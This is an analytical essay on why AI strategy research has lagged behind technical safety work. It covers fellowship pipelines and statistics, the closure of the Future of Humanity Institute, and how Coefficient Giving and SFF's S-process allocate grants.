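By April 2023, Muehlhauser was ready to name policies that he thought would probably reduce existential risk, and he listed them in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023). Several would give the government more control over AI development, for instance by requiring licences for the most advanced models and large clusters of chips. Others would require companies to test models, protect them from theft and report accidents. He also suggested public money for safety research, clearer liability for harm and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly.

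He warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do more harm than good. As far as he knew, no one had worked them out in enough detail for a government to adopt them immediately. These were his own opinions, and he disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board without pay or shares in the company.

One footnote gives a real example of uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm. In 2022 Muehlhauser weakly favoured measures to strengthen the United States in AI, such as subsidies for making chips. A year later he weakly expected them to do harm, because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, though he said more analysis could change his mind again. A donor who had funded a campaign based on his earlier view would have paid for something Muehlhauser now thought slightly harmful.

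The list still shows some progress since 2020, because Muehlhauser could now answer part of the question about speed. He thought being able to slow AI down during the most dangerous period was more important than slowing it down immediately, and most of his 12 ideas would help make that possible. But he hadn't shown that slower progress would be safer overall, and he didn't expect his post to convince anyone.

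In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen still saw "substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement" about AI's future and the effects of different policies. They responded by trying several approaches and adjusting as they learned. They named some measures they found valuable, including California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow safety and security practices. They also thought governments could and should already use many policies to reduce catastrophic risks.

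The funders continued to fund work that might prove them wrong. Groups they had funded produced two papers with conflicting evidence on whether language models make biological attacks easier. They also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged their views on AI risk. Funding such work is less useful for testing a measure meant to prevent a single catastrophe, because people may not learn that the measure failed until it is too late.

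Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that her organisation had identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it decided to wait for more research. Children suffered irreversible damage in the meantime. "Uncertainty doesn't have to mean inaction," she said. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because reducing children's exposure to lead is clearly good and a funder mainly has to find out how to do it well, whereas with some AI policies the funder doesn't know whether success would be good.

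By 2026 Coefficient Giving was spending much faster, mainly because AI timelines had shortened and it expected new donors. Neither reason shows that experts now agree on which goals to pursue. It had also set up a team, led by Claire Zabel, to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives soon, which suggests it still saw important open questions about strategy.

Shorter timelines can make a funder spend more even if it learns nothing about which policies work. A funder's threshold depends partly on what else the money could do, including what it might achieve if saved for later. If transformative AI is close, saving is less attractive. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold to one unit per $60,000 would be enough to approve the grant with a 20% chance of harm. Coefficient hasn't said that it lowered its threshold in this way, and it expects to keep rejecting many good proposals.

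Coefficient seems to have found more goals it trusts. Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that Coefficient wanted dozens of new projects, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies and technology for checking whether countries keep to an AI agreement. He now said a lack of grantmakers was holding up most of the money. He also expected new staff on his team to spend much of their time developing strategy for particular areas, so some strategy work may be growing inside Coefficient, where a count of research organisations would miss it.

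Coefficient Giving is similarly cautious in its plans for American policy. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would take over the US AI policy grants from Muehlhauser. Watney wanted philanthropy to make sure there are "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and thoughtful people to debate them. Having several options ready is useful if nobody yet knows which one a government will need, but someone still has to vet them.

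### The calls to pace AI development

Muehlhauser's question about the speed of AI progress came up again in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for developers to pace their most advanced work and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Employees of AI companies had already written an open letter asking governments to pace development. Strategy researchers had discussed the idea in private, and now the heads of two companies that could act on it supported it.

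Fist, Khan and colleagues, policy researchers who examined the employees' letter, wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) that they weren't certain the benefits of pacing outweighed its downsides. They also saw no consensus on how to manage the risks of rapidly improving AI. They were particularly concerned that AI systems might take over the research that improves AI, which could speed up progress with little warning.

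Fist and colleagues would begin pacing by setting a threshold for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed it, the government would encourage the company to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This is narrower than slowing all AI development, and it postpones the decision to slow down until there is evidence of danger. Researchers would still have to choose the threshold, and if it were too high, it might not give warning in time.

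Fist and colleagues tried to avoid sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether a policy would help or harm, by choosing policies that should do little damage if their view of the risks is wrong. Each policy had to be cheap or clearly useful even if AI never automates its own research. It also could not put more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others could easily misuse. They recommended, for example, giving the US government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year so that officials would understand what AI companies are building.

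These criteria reduce the chance of harm but can't remove it. Fist and colleagues also recommended extending America's lead over China, partly to gain time for managing the risks. A clear lead could allow more precautions, as in the 2013 race model, but China might respond by racing harder. Muehlhauser had changed his mind about subsidies for American AI because of a similar conflict between strengthening one country and speeding up AI development everywhere.

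Even a government convinced that slower AI development is safer would have trouble enforcing an international agreement. Countries would need to check how their rivals use large data centres without seeing commercial or military secrets. Fist and colleagues found that the technology for this was immature and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on it. Without this technology, a country that slowed down couldn't be sure that its rivals had done the same, and less careful rivals might take the lead.

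The calls to pace AI mostly reflect greater urgency. Researchers now have a clearer idea of which preparations would be useful under several strategies, and of how a government might slow particular kinds of research. They still disagree about whether slower progress would be safer overall, which depends on who slows down, when, and what they do with the extra time.

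## Training and employing strategy researchers

Even funders who know which questions to pay for need researchers who can answer them. Farquhar thought in 2017 that non-technical funding had probably fallen behind because the route into non-technical work was harder to define and improve than the route into technical work. In his post on the AI Impacts site, he suggested a master's or doctoral course in AI strategy and policy at an existing university.

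Farquhar didn't test this explanation. One way to test it is to follow two people as they try to enter the field, one who wants to do technical safety research and one who wants to do strategy research, and see where the second gets stuck.

### The first course and the first project

Technical students can take a degree in computer science and then a short course on AI safety. Strategy students can take a similar short course, but there is no standard degree for them to take first. GovAI, for example, runs a remote policy course with twelve weeks of part-time reading, workshops and seminars. Sixteen people finished it in 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Twelve weeks is long enough to learn the literature on AI races, but Farquhar's doctoral students would have had years to practise turning a vague worry into a question they could answer, the skill Flynn thought was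 rare.

After a course, many people apply for a fellowship, which pays them to do research for two or three months under an experienced supervisor. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, takes about 120 fellows at a time and has about 100 mentors. Its autumn 2026 fellowship lasts ten weeks. Fellows get $5,000 a month, free housing and meals, and $8,000 a month for computing, according to MATS (2026).

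Applicants to MATS choose one or more research tracks. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives these figures for the summer 2026 fellowship:

| Track | Applicants | Offers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical (experiments on AI models) | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
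| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |
| Everyone, counted once | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

About 20% of MATS applicants chose policy and strategy, but they received 17 offers, at most 13% of the total. Probably fewer than 17 of these offers were for policy and strategy work, because MATS lists an offer under every track the applicant chose. Someone who chose both empirical research and policy may have spent the summer running experiments.

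GovAI's three-month fellowship covers only AI governance. It hosted 81 fellows in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, although GovAI's director put the number at 74. The programme received 18,000 applications, or about 220 for each place, though some people probably applied to more than one of the year's three rounds. The Institute for Law & AI, which does legal research, received 9.5 times as many fellowship applications as in the previous year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

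With this many applicants, a lack of interest can't be holding governance back. A lack of suitable people is harder to rule out, because applying takes little effort. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, found 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy. Most had plenty of applicants, but at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for. Either the rejected applicants weren't good enough, or overworked selectors missed some who were. Many technical fellowships also leave places empty, so this problem isn't specific to governance.

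Most governance fellows study policy, and few programmes teach strategy in the strict sense. The clearest exception is a track described in MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting*, whose fellows study how the transition to advanced AI will unfold and what people could do today to improve the long-run outcome. Some make quantitative forecasts. Others write scenarios or run tabletop exercises, and Muehlhauser's critic had complained in 2021 that hardly anyone was doing either.

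### Showing that someone can do the work

At the end of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their organisations had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they looked for recruits who needed little help. The best evidence of this was having already worked with the person, followed by a strong recommendation from a researcher they trusted.

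Hiring based on recommendations is harder on strategy applicants. Hundreds of technical safety researchers could write a recommendation, but only about 33 people worked at strategy organisations in the strict sense in 2025. A student who has never worked with any of them will struggle to get a reference that an employer trusts.

A good test would help that student. One of Flynn's readers had proposed using an essay that anyone could write in an afternoon. MATS tried something a little like this in summer 2026, when 82 applicants to its policy and governance tracks took a writing test. MATS then checked whether the applicants mentors wanted had done better on it than the rest.

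MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* (2026) found that, in random pairs of one applicant mentors wanted and one they didn't, the wanted applicant had the higher rubric score about 53% of the time. A useless test would give 50%, and the sample was so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 69%. MATS's scores for the rest of the application did better, at 71% for the policy and strategy track. Neither figure measures how well the scores predict good research, because mentors made their choices before the fellowship began.

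Over three rounds of the fellowship, MATS (2026) found that technical applicants' scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings, even though coding tests look more objective. This may be partly because few low scorers got in, which left little variation in scores among the fellows. The whole application explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the round.

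The technical route is not much better than the strategy route at spotting talent in advance. Its advantage is that a technical fellow can usually finish a project with a measured result to show strangers. A fellow who writes about who will hold power after the AI transition has only an essay to show, and an employer has to know the subject well to judge it.

Established lines of research also make a field easier for beginners. Teichman found that technical organisations mostly wanted "Iterators", people who can quickly run experiments within an existing research programme. Most of these organisations expected to value "Connectors", people who start new lines of research, more highly within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Strategy has few programmes for Iterators to join, apart from topics such as AI races, so more of its beginners have to be Connectors from the start.

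### From a fellowship to a senior post

Most fellows seem to stay in the field. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes and found that about 80% were working in AI safety. That figure is probably too high. He judged by eye what counted as AI safety, and he could only find people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have left the field have less reason to do.

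GovAI reports that about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. The rest are mostly in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, including technical AI safety. Clay would have counted some of these people as still in AI safety, so the difference between 60% and 80% doesn't show that governance fellows do worse.

About 11% of the people in Clay's data did another fellowship afterwards. The figure was 7% for MATS, 10% for GovAI, 15% for Pivotal and 20% for ERA. ERA has supported more than 200 fellows in total, according to its *Alumni outcomes*. A second fellowship can be useful training, but it can also mean the first one didn't lead to a job.

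Some governance fellowships lead to strategy jobs. Former fellows of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, have joined the AI Futures Project, one of the few organisations that mainly do strategy research. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* also lists the Future of Life Institute and the RAND think tank among former fellows' employers. IAPS gives fellows weekly career coaching and gives some of them money to live on while they change careers.

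But strategy organisations have very few jobs. If the number of positions at the strictly defined strategy groups, now 33, grew by 10% a year and another 10% of staff left each year, there would be six or seven vacancies a year. These percentages are made up, but even if they were three times as high, there would be only about 20 vacancies a year for a few hundred governance and policy fellows. Most of those fellows will have to work on something else.

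Technical fellows have more places to work. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to take at least 20 fellows annually, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. AI companies also run training programmes. OpenAI started a five-month safety fellowship in September 2026, and its listed priorities include robustness, safety evaluation and the oversight of AI agents, but not strategy. According to an unofficial copy of an Anthropic announcement, more than 40% of the company's first group of fellows later joined it full time.

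GovAI offers one of the few positions between a fellowship and a permanent research post. Its Research Scholars work there for a year, choosing their own topics with support from senior staff. GovAI had 15 scholars in 2025 and hoped to support 18 to 20 in 2026. It has kept on three former scholars as Research Fellows.

Senior researchers are scarce on both routes, but a small field has more trouble replacing them. If a group of eight takes on four beginners, half its staff may have to spend part of their time supervising them. The group then publishes less for a year or two, which may be hard to explain to a donor. A larger organisation can hire managers to do some of the supervising.

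Teichman also found that technically strong applicants for governance jobs often didn't know how government works. They might not know which agency handles a problem, or how to work with people from the other party. His interviewees thought people learn this mainly by working in government, and he recommended placing fellows in congressional offices and agencies. But he interviewed few governance organisations, so this finding is weaker than his findings on technical jobs.

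Some of these jobs are closed to most applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that a government post may require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and that people who work on American policy usually have to live in Washington. Someone studying the long-run effects of AI doesn't have to meet any of these requirements. But if strategy researchers never work in government, they may recommend things no government could do, as one of Flynn's readers warned.

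### Whether the programmes pick the wrong people

In 2025 a graduate of Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people who haven't yet started university, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the field's training had become too focused on research. After Non-Trivial, the writer had spent six months applying to fellowships without success. The writer found more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety and governance, but only three were for people who didn't want to be researchers. Each of the three accepted at most 2% of applicants.

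According to this argument, the fellowships determine who enters the field as well as training researchers. A person who would make an excellent campaigner or manager may be only a good researcher, get rejected, and conclude that AI safety has no place for them. Employers make the problem worse by treating a research fellowship as proof of commitment, even when they are hiring a manager. A survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism had found that they most wanted to recruit people with skills in leadership, policy and media work.

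The writer had spent about 30 hours on the question and claimed only medium confidence. One experienced employer replied that researchers can learn to manage adequately, but managers from outside can rarely learn enough about the technical work to set good priorities. The employer had also hired several people who showed little sign of prior commitment to the cause. The writer said the reply had changed their mind. A former civil servant agreed with the employer, having once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at another organisation, all of whom dropped out.

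This exchange was mostly about technical organisations. A strategy institute needs a director who can judge arguments about economics and war, and neither a coding background nor a business degree obviously prepares someone for that. MATS's figures do support the claim that programmes filter strongly for research. Mentors wanted none of the 91 policy and governance applicants who had low scores for research skills. That is reasonable for a research fellowship, but people who might have run an institute well would have needed another way into the field.

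Some programmes have started to train people for roles other than research. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* was for people heading into jobs where research isn't the main duty, such as operations, communications and programme management. MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field. These changes could help strategy research indirectly, because researchers who don't have to run the office have more time to supervise.

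The complaint that the programmes select too heavily for research ability doesn't explain why strategy has lagged behind technical research, since strategy is also research. Such selection should favour strategy researchers over campaigners, but non-technical work grew mostly at regulators, think tanks and campaign groups.

### Four homes for strategy research

Training strategy researchers helps only if an institution can employ them afterwards. Their most important employer was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and, according to Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, directed it until it closed. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which from 2020 barred it from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff contracts, and the institute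 closed on 16 April 2024.

The Future of Humanity Institute blamed growing administrative obstacles within the faculty. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, described a "gradual suffocation" in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He also thought the institute might have needed to put more effort into university politics and faculty relations, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. Sandberg warned that his history was neither unbiased nor complete, and Oxford said little publicly about its reasons. It is therefore uncertain why the faculty acted, though the effect on hiring is clear.

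Donors couldn't solve this problem by offering more money, because the faculty wouldn't let the institute raise funds. The freeze covered 2022, when the FTX Future Fund was giving freely, and 2023, when ChatGPT had drawn the attention of governments around the world to AI. The philosophy faculty may have had good reasons to resist a fast-growing institute that did little ordinary teaching or philosophy. If so, that is a reason to expect similar trouble in other departments.

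A rough calculation suggests that the institute's freeze and closure can explain part of strategy's lag, but not all of it. Suppose five of the institute's ten researchers in 2022 worked on strategy, and the institute then grew fourfold, as GovAI did on the staff lists. It would have had 20 strategy researchers by 2025, which would have raised the strict total from 33 to 53. The comparable total for 2022 is 36, so strategy would have grown by about half instead of shrinking slightly. It would still have grown more slowly than technical work, which more than doubled.

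GovAI began at Yale in 2016 and became a non-profit in 2021, according to GovAI (2026). In between, it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Farquhar noted in 2017 that members of a Yale group worked for little or no pay, and that group was probably GovAI. GovAI called 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation, so another charity probably handled its accounts for a while after 2021.

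GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. About 60% went on staff, including fellows, and 20% on offices and equipment. Its staff grew from around 30 to 40, and it moved its main office from Oxford to London, closer to the government. Much of its recent hiring was for operations and recruitment, to prepare for up to 30 more staff and 100 fellows a year.

As it grew, GovAI concentrated on questions that officials and companies were already asking. For example, its researchers compared the cost of building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and the United States, estimated how much AI could raise the risk of a biological attack, and advised companies on their safety rules. This work is useful, but it doesn't address how humanity should handle the AI transition as a whole. GovAI planned to start work in 2026 on the automation of AI research, which is much closer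 to that question.

Judging by GovAI's report, strategy research probably fell further behind technical work between 2022 and 2025. The staff lists left this open, because strategy could have kept pace if a little over half of GovAI's staff did strategy research in both years. But at the end of 2025, GovAI had 17 people on its research team and 40 full-time staff. If the 17 include the visiting scholars, fewer than half of the staff were researchers. Most of the projects GovAI describes were also on policy.

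The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) shows that a university can be a good home for a large institute. A $55 million grant established it at Georgetown University and gave it about as much each year as GovAI spent in 2025. This meant CSET could hire for several years without waiting for another grant. CSET has also become a funder, and FAR.AI named it as one of its principal supporters in 2025.

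CSET's subject also suits its location in Washington, where officials want to know about Chinese AI companies and the supply of computer chips. Many of them would want to know even if transformative AI never arrived. CSET's breadth makes it a less useful example for strategy research, because a donor could copy its funding and location and still end up with a general technology think tank.

Forethought, whose researchers wrote about AI-enabled coups, has kept closest to the questions the Future of Humanity Institute used to study. No faculty can freeze its hiring, and its researchers can study a question before an official asks it. But the 2025 staff list has only eight people, fewer than GovAI added in a single year.

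CSET and GovAI both grew large by studying questions that governments and companies wanted answered. An independent institute that studies the long run relies on donors instead, so its size will depend on how many of them care about its questions. A university could in theory offer such an institute permanent posts, which donors rarely can. But Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had donors, closed in 2024 after its faculty froze its hiring and fundraising.

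### Research that stays private

Some strategy research is hard for newcomers to learn from because nobody publishes it. One reason for not publishing is the risk that true information will help someone do harm, which researchers call an "information hazard". The Future of Humanity Institute helped to develop this idea. A detailed account of how AI could help someone attack an electricity grid is an obvious example. A convincing argument that the first country to build very capable AI will dominate the others could also be dangerous, because it might encourage governments to race.

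Secrecy does more damage in strategy research than in a field with plenty of published work. A newcomer who can't see earlier attempts at a question may spend months repeating one that failed. Unpublished work also does little to help its author get a job, since an employer who doesn't know the author can't judge it.

The best-documented cases of strategy work not being shared openly are Rethink Priorities' survey of policy goals, whose findings readers at first had to request, and the private strategy work that Muehlhauser mentioned. Neither shows that secrecy has hidden much important work.

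People also keep work private for reasons unrelated to dangerous information. In September 2025 GovAI held a closed discussion of Britain's role in international AI policy for 10 to 15 experts, under a rule that lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Such rules help officials speak freely. A company that asks for comments on its draft safety policy will also expect the adviser to be discreet. A student outside these circles misses the discussion whatever the reason for privacy, but in these cases an invitation or an internship would solve the problem.

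Withheld research is a plausible obstacle, but there is little evidence for it. Nobody has counted how many strategy papers go unpublished or asked researchers why they withhold them. Forethought, GovAI and the AI Futures Project have published a great deal, so a newcomer in 2026 has far more to read than Flynn's applicants did in 2017.

### Jobs in companies and governments

Experienced strategy researchers are useful to AI companies and governments, which can often offer more influence than a small institute and sometimes much more money. In 2025 GovAI's departing Research Scholars took jobs at the UK AI Security Institute, Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Former fellows went to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among other places. Technical researchers made similar moves in 2016, when several leading ones left the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine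 Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute for DeepMind and OpenAI.

Whether these moves are losses depends on the field's goals. GovAI trains people partly because governments lack expertise, so it counts a fellow who joins the AI Security Institute as a success. Strategy researchers who work in government may also get to apply their research. But they will have less time to publish and will probably stop supervising newcomers, which matters in a field with so few supervisors.

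GovAI reduces this problem by lending staff to other organisations. In 2025 it lent out more staff than before, including to Britain's technology ministry and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Researchers on loan learn how officials make decisions and can bring that knowledge back. Markus Anderljung, who leads GovAI's research, once worked in the British Cabinet Office under a similar arrangement.

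It is hard to tell how many people strategy research has lost. Clay estimated that about 30 of the people in his data, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. He left out people on safety teams, so the total at those companies is higher. But his figures cover everyone who did a fellowship. Most of them were never strategy researchers and many were at the start of their careers, so the figures provide little evidence about whether experienced people leave.

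The staff lists are only weak evidence. The three people Rethink Priorities lost between 2022 and 2025 may have left for better-paid jobs, but Rethink Priorities may also have had less money for the work or moved them to another cause. Those three people were almost a tenth of the field's workforce.

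## How grants are decided, and which work that favours

A strategy group that wants to replace a researcher or hire more has to persuade a grantmaker to pay for them. Grantmakers work under pressures that have little to do with the merits of strategy research, such as staff shortages and the tax rules on lobbying. These can move money towards other work even if everyone involved thinks strategy is important.

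### From a first conversation to an approved grant

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications, according to Manifund. An investigator then estimates whether the grant would do enough good per dollar to meet Coefficient's threshold. If it would, the investigator recommends an amount and asks for approval.

Coefficient Giving sped up both the investigation and the approval of grants in 2026. It wrote in September that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Staff had also cut steps that caused delay, especially for proposals that were clearly good enough. These changes allowed Jacob Tsimerman's institute to get a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

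Requiring fewer sign-offs should help unusual projects. If each person who must agree has a 70% chance of approving a strange but promising strategy proposal, it has a 24% chance of getting through four people and a 49% chance of getting through two. The real gain is probably smaller, because colleagues talk to each other and tend to have similar doubts.

Shorter investigations may have the opposite effect, because they favour people whose ability is easy to check. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so his mathematical ability was quick to confirm. Strategy research has no such prize, and a grantmaker may have to read several long papers to judge a researcher. Coefficient hasn't said that its faster process works against strategy proposals, so this is only a guess.

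### Why scarce staff time favours large grants

Coefficient's main constraint is staff time. It has 43 people on AI-focused teams, by Manifund's count, and expects to commit over $1 billion to AI this year, or about $23 million per person. A grantmaker who made only $100,000 grants would have to approve about 230 a year, roughly one every working day.

This can make a large grant more attractive than a small one that does more good per dollar. Suppose a grantmaker has 40 hours left and can investigate only one of two proposals:

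- A strategy researcher wants $200,000 and would do twice as much good per dollar as the threshold requires.
- A technical laboratory wants $20 million and would do 10% more good per dollar than the threshold requires.

The strategy grant would do as much extra good as another $200,000 spent at the threshold, and the laboratory grant as much as another $2 million. A grantmaker who wants to do the most good in 40 hours should therefore pick the laboratory. To match it, the strategy researcher would have to be 11 times as good as the threshold. The calculation leaves out the benefit that a few small grants start organisations that can later use millions.

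Coefficient Giving's published grants have become larger. Its main AI fund lists 189 grants worth $324 million for 2025, an average of $1.7 million. By November 2026 it listed 75 grants worth $241 million for the year, an average of $3.2 million. Grants added later could lower the 2026 average, but the list leaves out some of the year's largest grants, which would raise it. Coefficient says that most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

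Technical groups can use grants of this size more easily because they can spend money on computing. A laboratory that gets another $10 million can run more and larger experiments with the staff it already has. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and salaries high enough to attract the best people. Strategy groups could raise salaries too, but if their 33 researchers earned $150,000 each, doubling everyone's pay would cost only about $5 million a year.

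The table compares three recent Coefficient grants with an older policy grant and with the amounts the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended for strategy and governance groups in 2025.

| Recipient | Main work | Funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Technical alignment research | Coefficient | $160 million | Not stated |
| Redwood Research | Technical safety research | Coefficient | Over $70 million | 2 years |
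| Epoch AI | Data and forecasts on AI progress | Coefficient | $68 million | 3 years |
| CSET | Technology and security policy | Open Philanthropy, 2019 | $55 million | 5 years |
| AI Futures Project | Scenarios of AI development | SFF | $2.0 million | 2025 round |
| GovAI | AI governance | SFF | $756,000 | 2025 round |
| IAPS | AI policy | SFF | $572,000 | 2025 round |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Strategy and related research | SFF | $200,000 | 2025 round |
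| Forethought | Strategy | SFF | $103,000 | 2025 round |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Macrostrategy | SFF | $60,000 | 2025 round |

Resolution is a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and its grant is the largest Coefficient has made for AI safety. Redwood studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers. At $300,000 per person, the 33 people at strategy groups in the strict sense would cost about $10 million a year. Redwood's grant provides more than three times that amount each year. Resolution's grant would pay for all 33 people for 16 years.

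The gap between the top and bottom of the table exaggerates how badly strategy work does, because SFF is a much smaller funder than Coefficient. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, so SFF's $756,000 could have covered only about 6% of that. Strategy groups may also have received larger grants from Coefficient that aren't in the table.

Epoch's grant partly funds strategy work, because working out whether the AI transition will take months or decades requires the kind of data Epoch collects. If a third of the grant supports strategy, that share is about $7.6 million a year, more than the six SFF recommendations in the table combined. But the data doesn't show what a government should do if the transition turns out to be fast, and the people who might work that out need separate grants.

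Scarce staff time gives Coefficient a reason to prefer large groups, and most strategy groups are small. It's less clear how much funding strategy work has lost as a result, because small technical groups face the same problem, and a list of successful grants leaves out the strategy researchers who asked for money and didn't get it.

### How the S-process combines opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses an algorithm called the S-process, short for "simulation process", to combine the judgements of its part-time recommenders. It described the steps when it announced its grants for the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

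Each recommender enters a marginal value function for each application, which is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the project has already received. The algorithm goes through the recommenders in turn, each time giving some of one recommender's budget to the project where that recommender thinks more money would do the most good. The recommenders then discuss the results, change their curves and run the simulation again.

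Funders fill in similar curves for the recommenders. A funder might greatly value Ann's advice on the first $50,000 but prefer to follow Ben after that. These curves determine how much money each recommender directs, and the funders can still adjust the grants at the end.

Suppose a funder gives Ann and Ben $100,000 each. They score three projects on how much good each $50,000 would do, and both think no project can use more than $100,000.

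| Project | Ann, first $50,000 | Ann, second $50,000 | Ben, first $50,000 | Ben, second $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy group | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical laboratory | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Fellowship | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Ann goes first and gives $50,000 to the strategy group, the option she scores highest. Ben gives $50,000 to the laboratory. Ann now scores giving more to the strategy group at 3 points, the laboratory's second $50,000 at 7 and the fellowship at 6, so she chooses the laboratory. The laboratory is now fully funded, and Ben gives his last $50,000 to the fellowship.

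The strategy group gets $50,000 even though Ben thinks it's worthless. If the funder trusted Ben more and gave him $150,000 and Ann $50,000, the result would be the same. A committee that averaged the scores would split the money between the laboratory and the fellowship, because both have a higher average than the strategy group's 5.

SFF designed its process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. This should help strategy research, since experts often disagree about which strategic questions matter. It also means an SFF grant is only weak evidence that most recommenders liked the project.

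In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added a simulated recommender, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which uses the average of all the recommenders' curves. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that GovAI got $431,000 of its $756,000 from the simulated recommender and nothing from the six people on the main track. The AI Futures Project got $1.53 million from the main track and only $144,000 from the simulated recommender. GovAI seems to have had broad, moderate support, while the AI Futures Project had some very keen supporters.

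Strategy did fairly well in that round. The AI Futures Project's $2.0 million was the largest amount on the published list. It, the Center on Long-Term Risk, Forethought, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative and the AI strategy team at Rethink Priorities together received about $2.4 million, or 7% of the $34.3 million total. That is more than double strategy's 3% share of the field's staff.

However, the AI Futures Project got 84% of the $2.4 million. The other four groups shared $391,000, about enough to pay one researcher for a year at a well-funded organisation. The Rethink Priorities team got only $28,000. Some of these groups may have asked for little or had plenty of money from elsewhere, but the results suggest that the S-process can provide a lot of money to a strategy group with keen supporters and very little to groups without them.

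A group's result can change greatly from one round to the next. GovAI got $5,000 in the second half of 2023 and was awarded far more in 2025, though it could collect $696,000 of the 2025 money, which was most of it, only by raising matching donations from others. The recommenders were different in 2025 and GovAI had grown, so it's hard to say how much of the change was luck.

### The dispute over the 2026 round

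SFF recommended $63.13 million in its main 2026 round, for 115 grants to 114 organisations. It had expected $14 million to $28 million. The biggest surprise was the "freedom" track, for projects that use AI to protect or expand people's freedom. SFF expected its recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $31.2 million, about half of the total. The main track's recommenders directed $13.5 million.

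Before SFF announced the grants, one of the recommenders published a critique called *SFF is very suboptimal*. SFF had told recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. One task was to skim 150 to 200 applications in an hour and score each one. The applications were so long that this recommender thought they had read none in full, and recommenders often used AI summaries. Applicants waited five months after the deadline for a decision.

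The writer also thought that some recommenders' curves didn't match their views. One recommender's curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. A recommender who thought the example might be about them agreed with the criticism, but said the limit made more sense in context. A limit like this would hurt a lab with a large computing bill much more than an eight-person strategy group.

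Hurried reading probably hurts strategy groups more than groups with measured results to report, because an argument about the balance of power is harder to summarise. The critique doesn't compare the two kinds of application, so this is an inference from how quickly people had to read them.

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process for SFF, corrected several points, saying that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and could divide up the detailed work. SFC also said that more than $8 million had gone out in April and May through faster "speculation grants". Even the critic thought that SFF's grants probably did over half as much good as a better system could with the same budget.

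A second dispute was about whether SFC should forward every grant that recommenders wanted. SFC had declined to handle some applications that evaluators had recommended. In September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC doesn't want to work with people who advocate violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI.

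SFC asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 grants whose overall effect was in dispute. It later said that earlier messages had wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. The panel has no formal power, but its opinions might still discourage SFC from handling a grant. SFC has named four of the panel's members, none of them a strategy group in the strict sense. Three of the four, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, were also among SFF's 2025 recommendations, so they were commenting on groups that compete with them for money.

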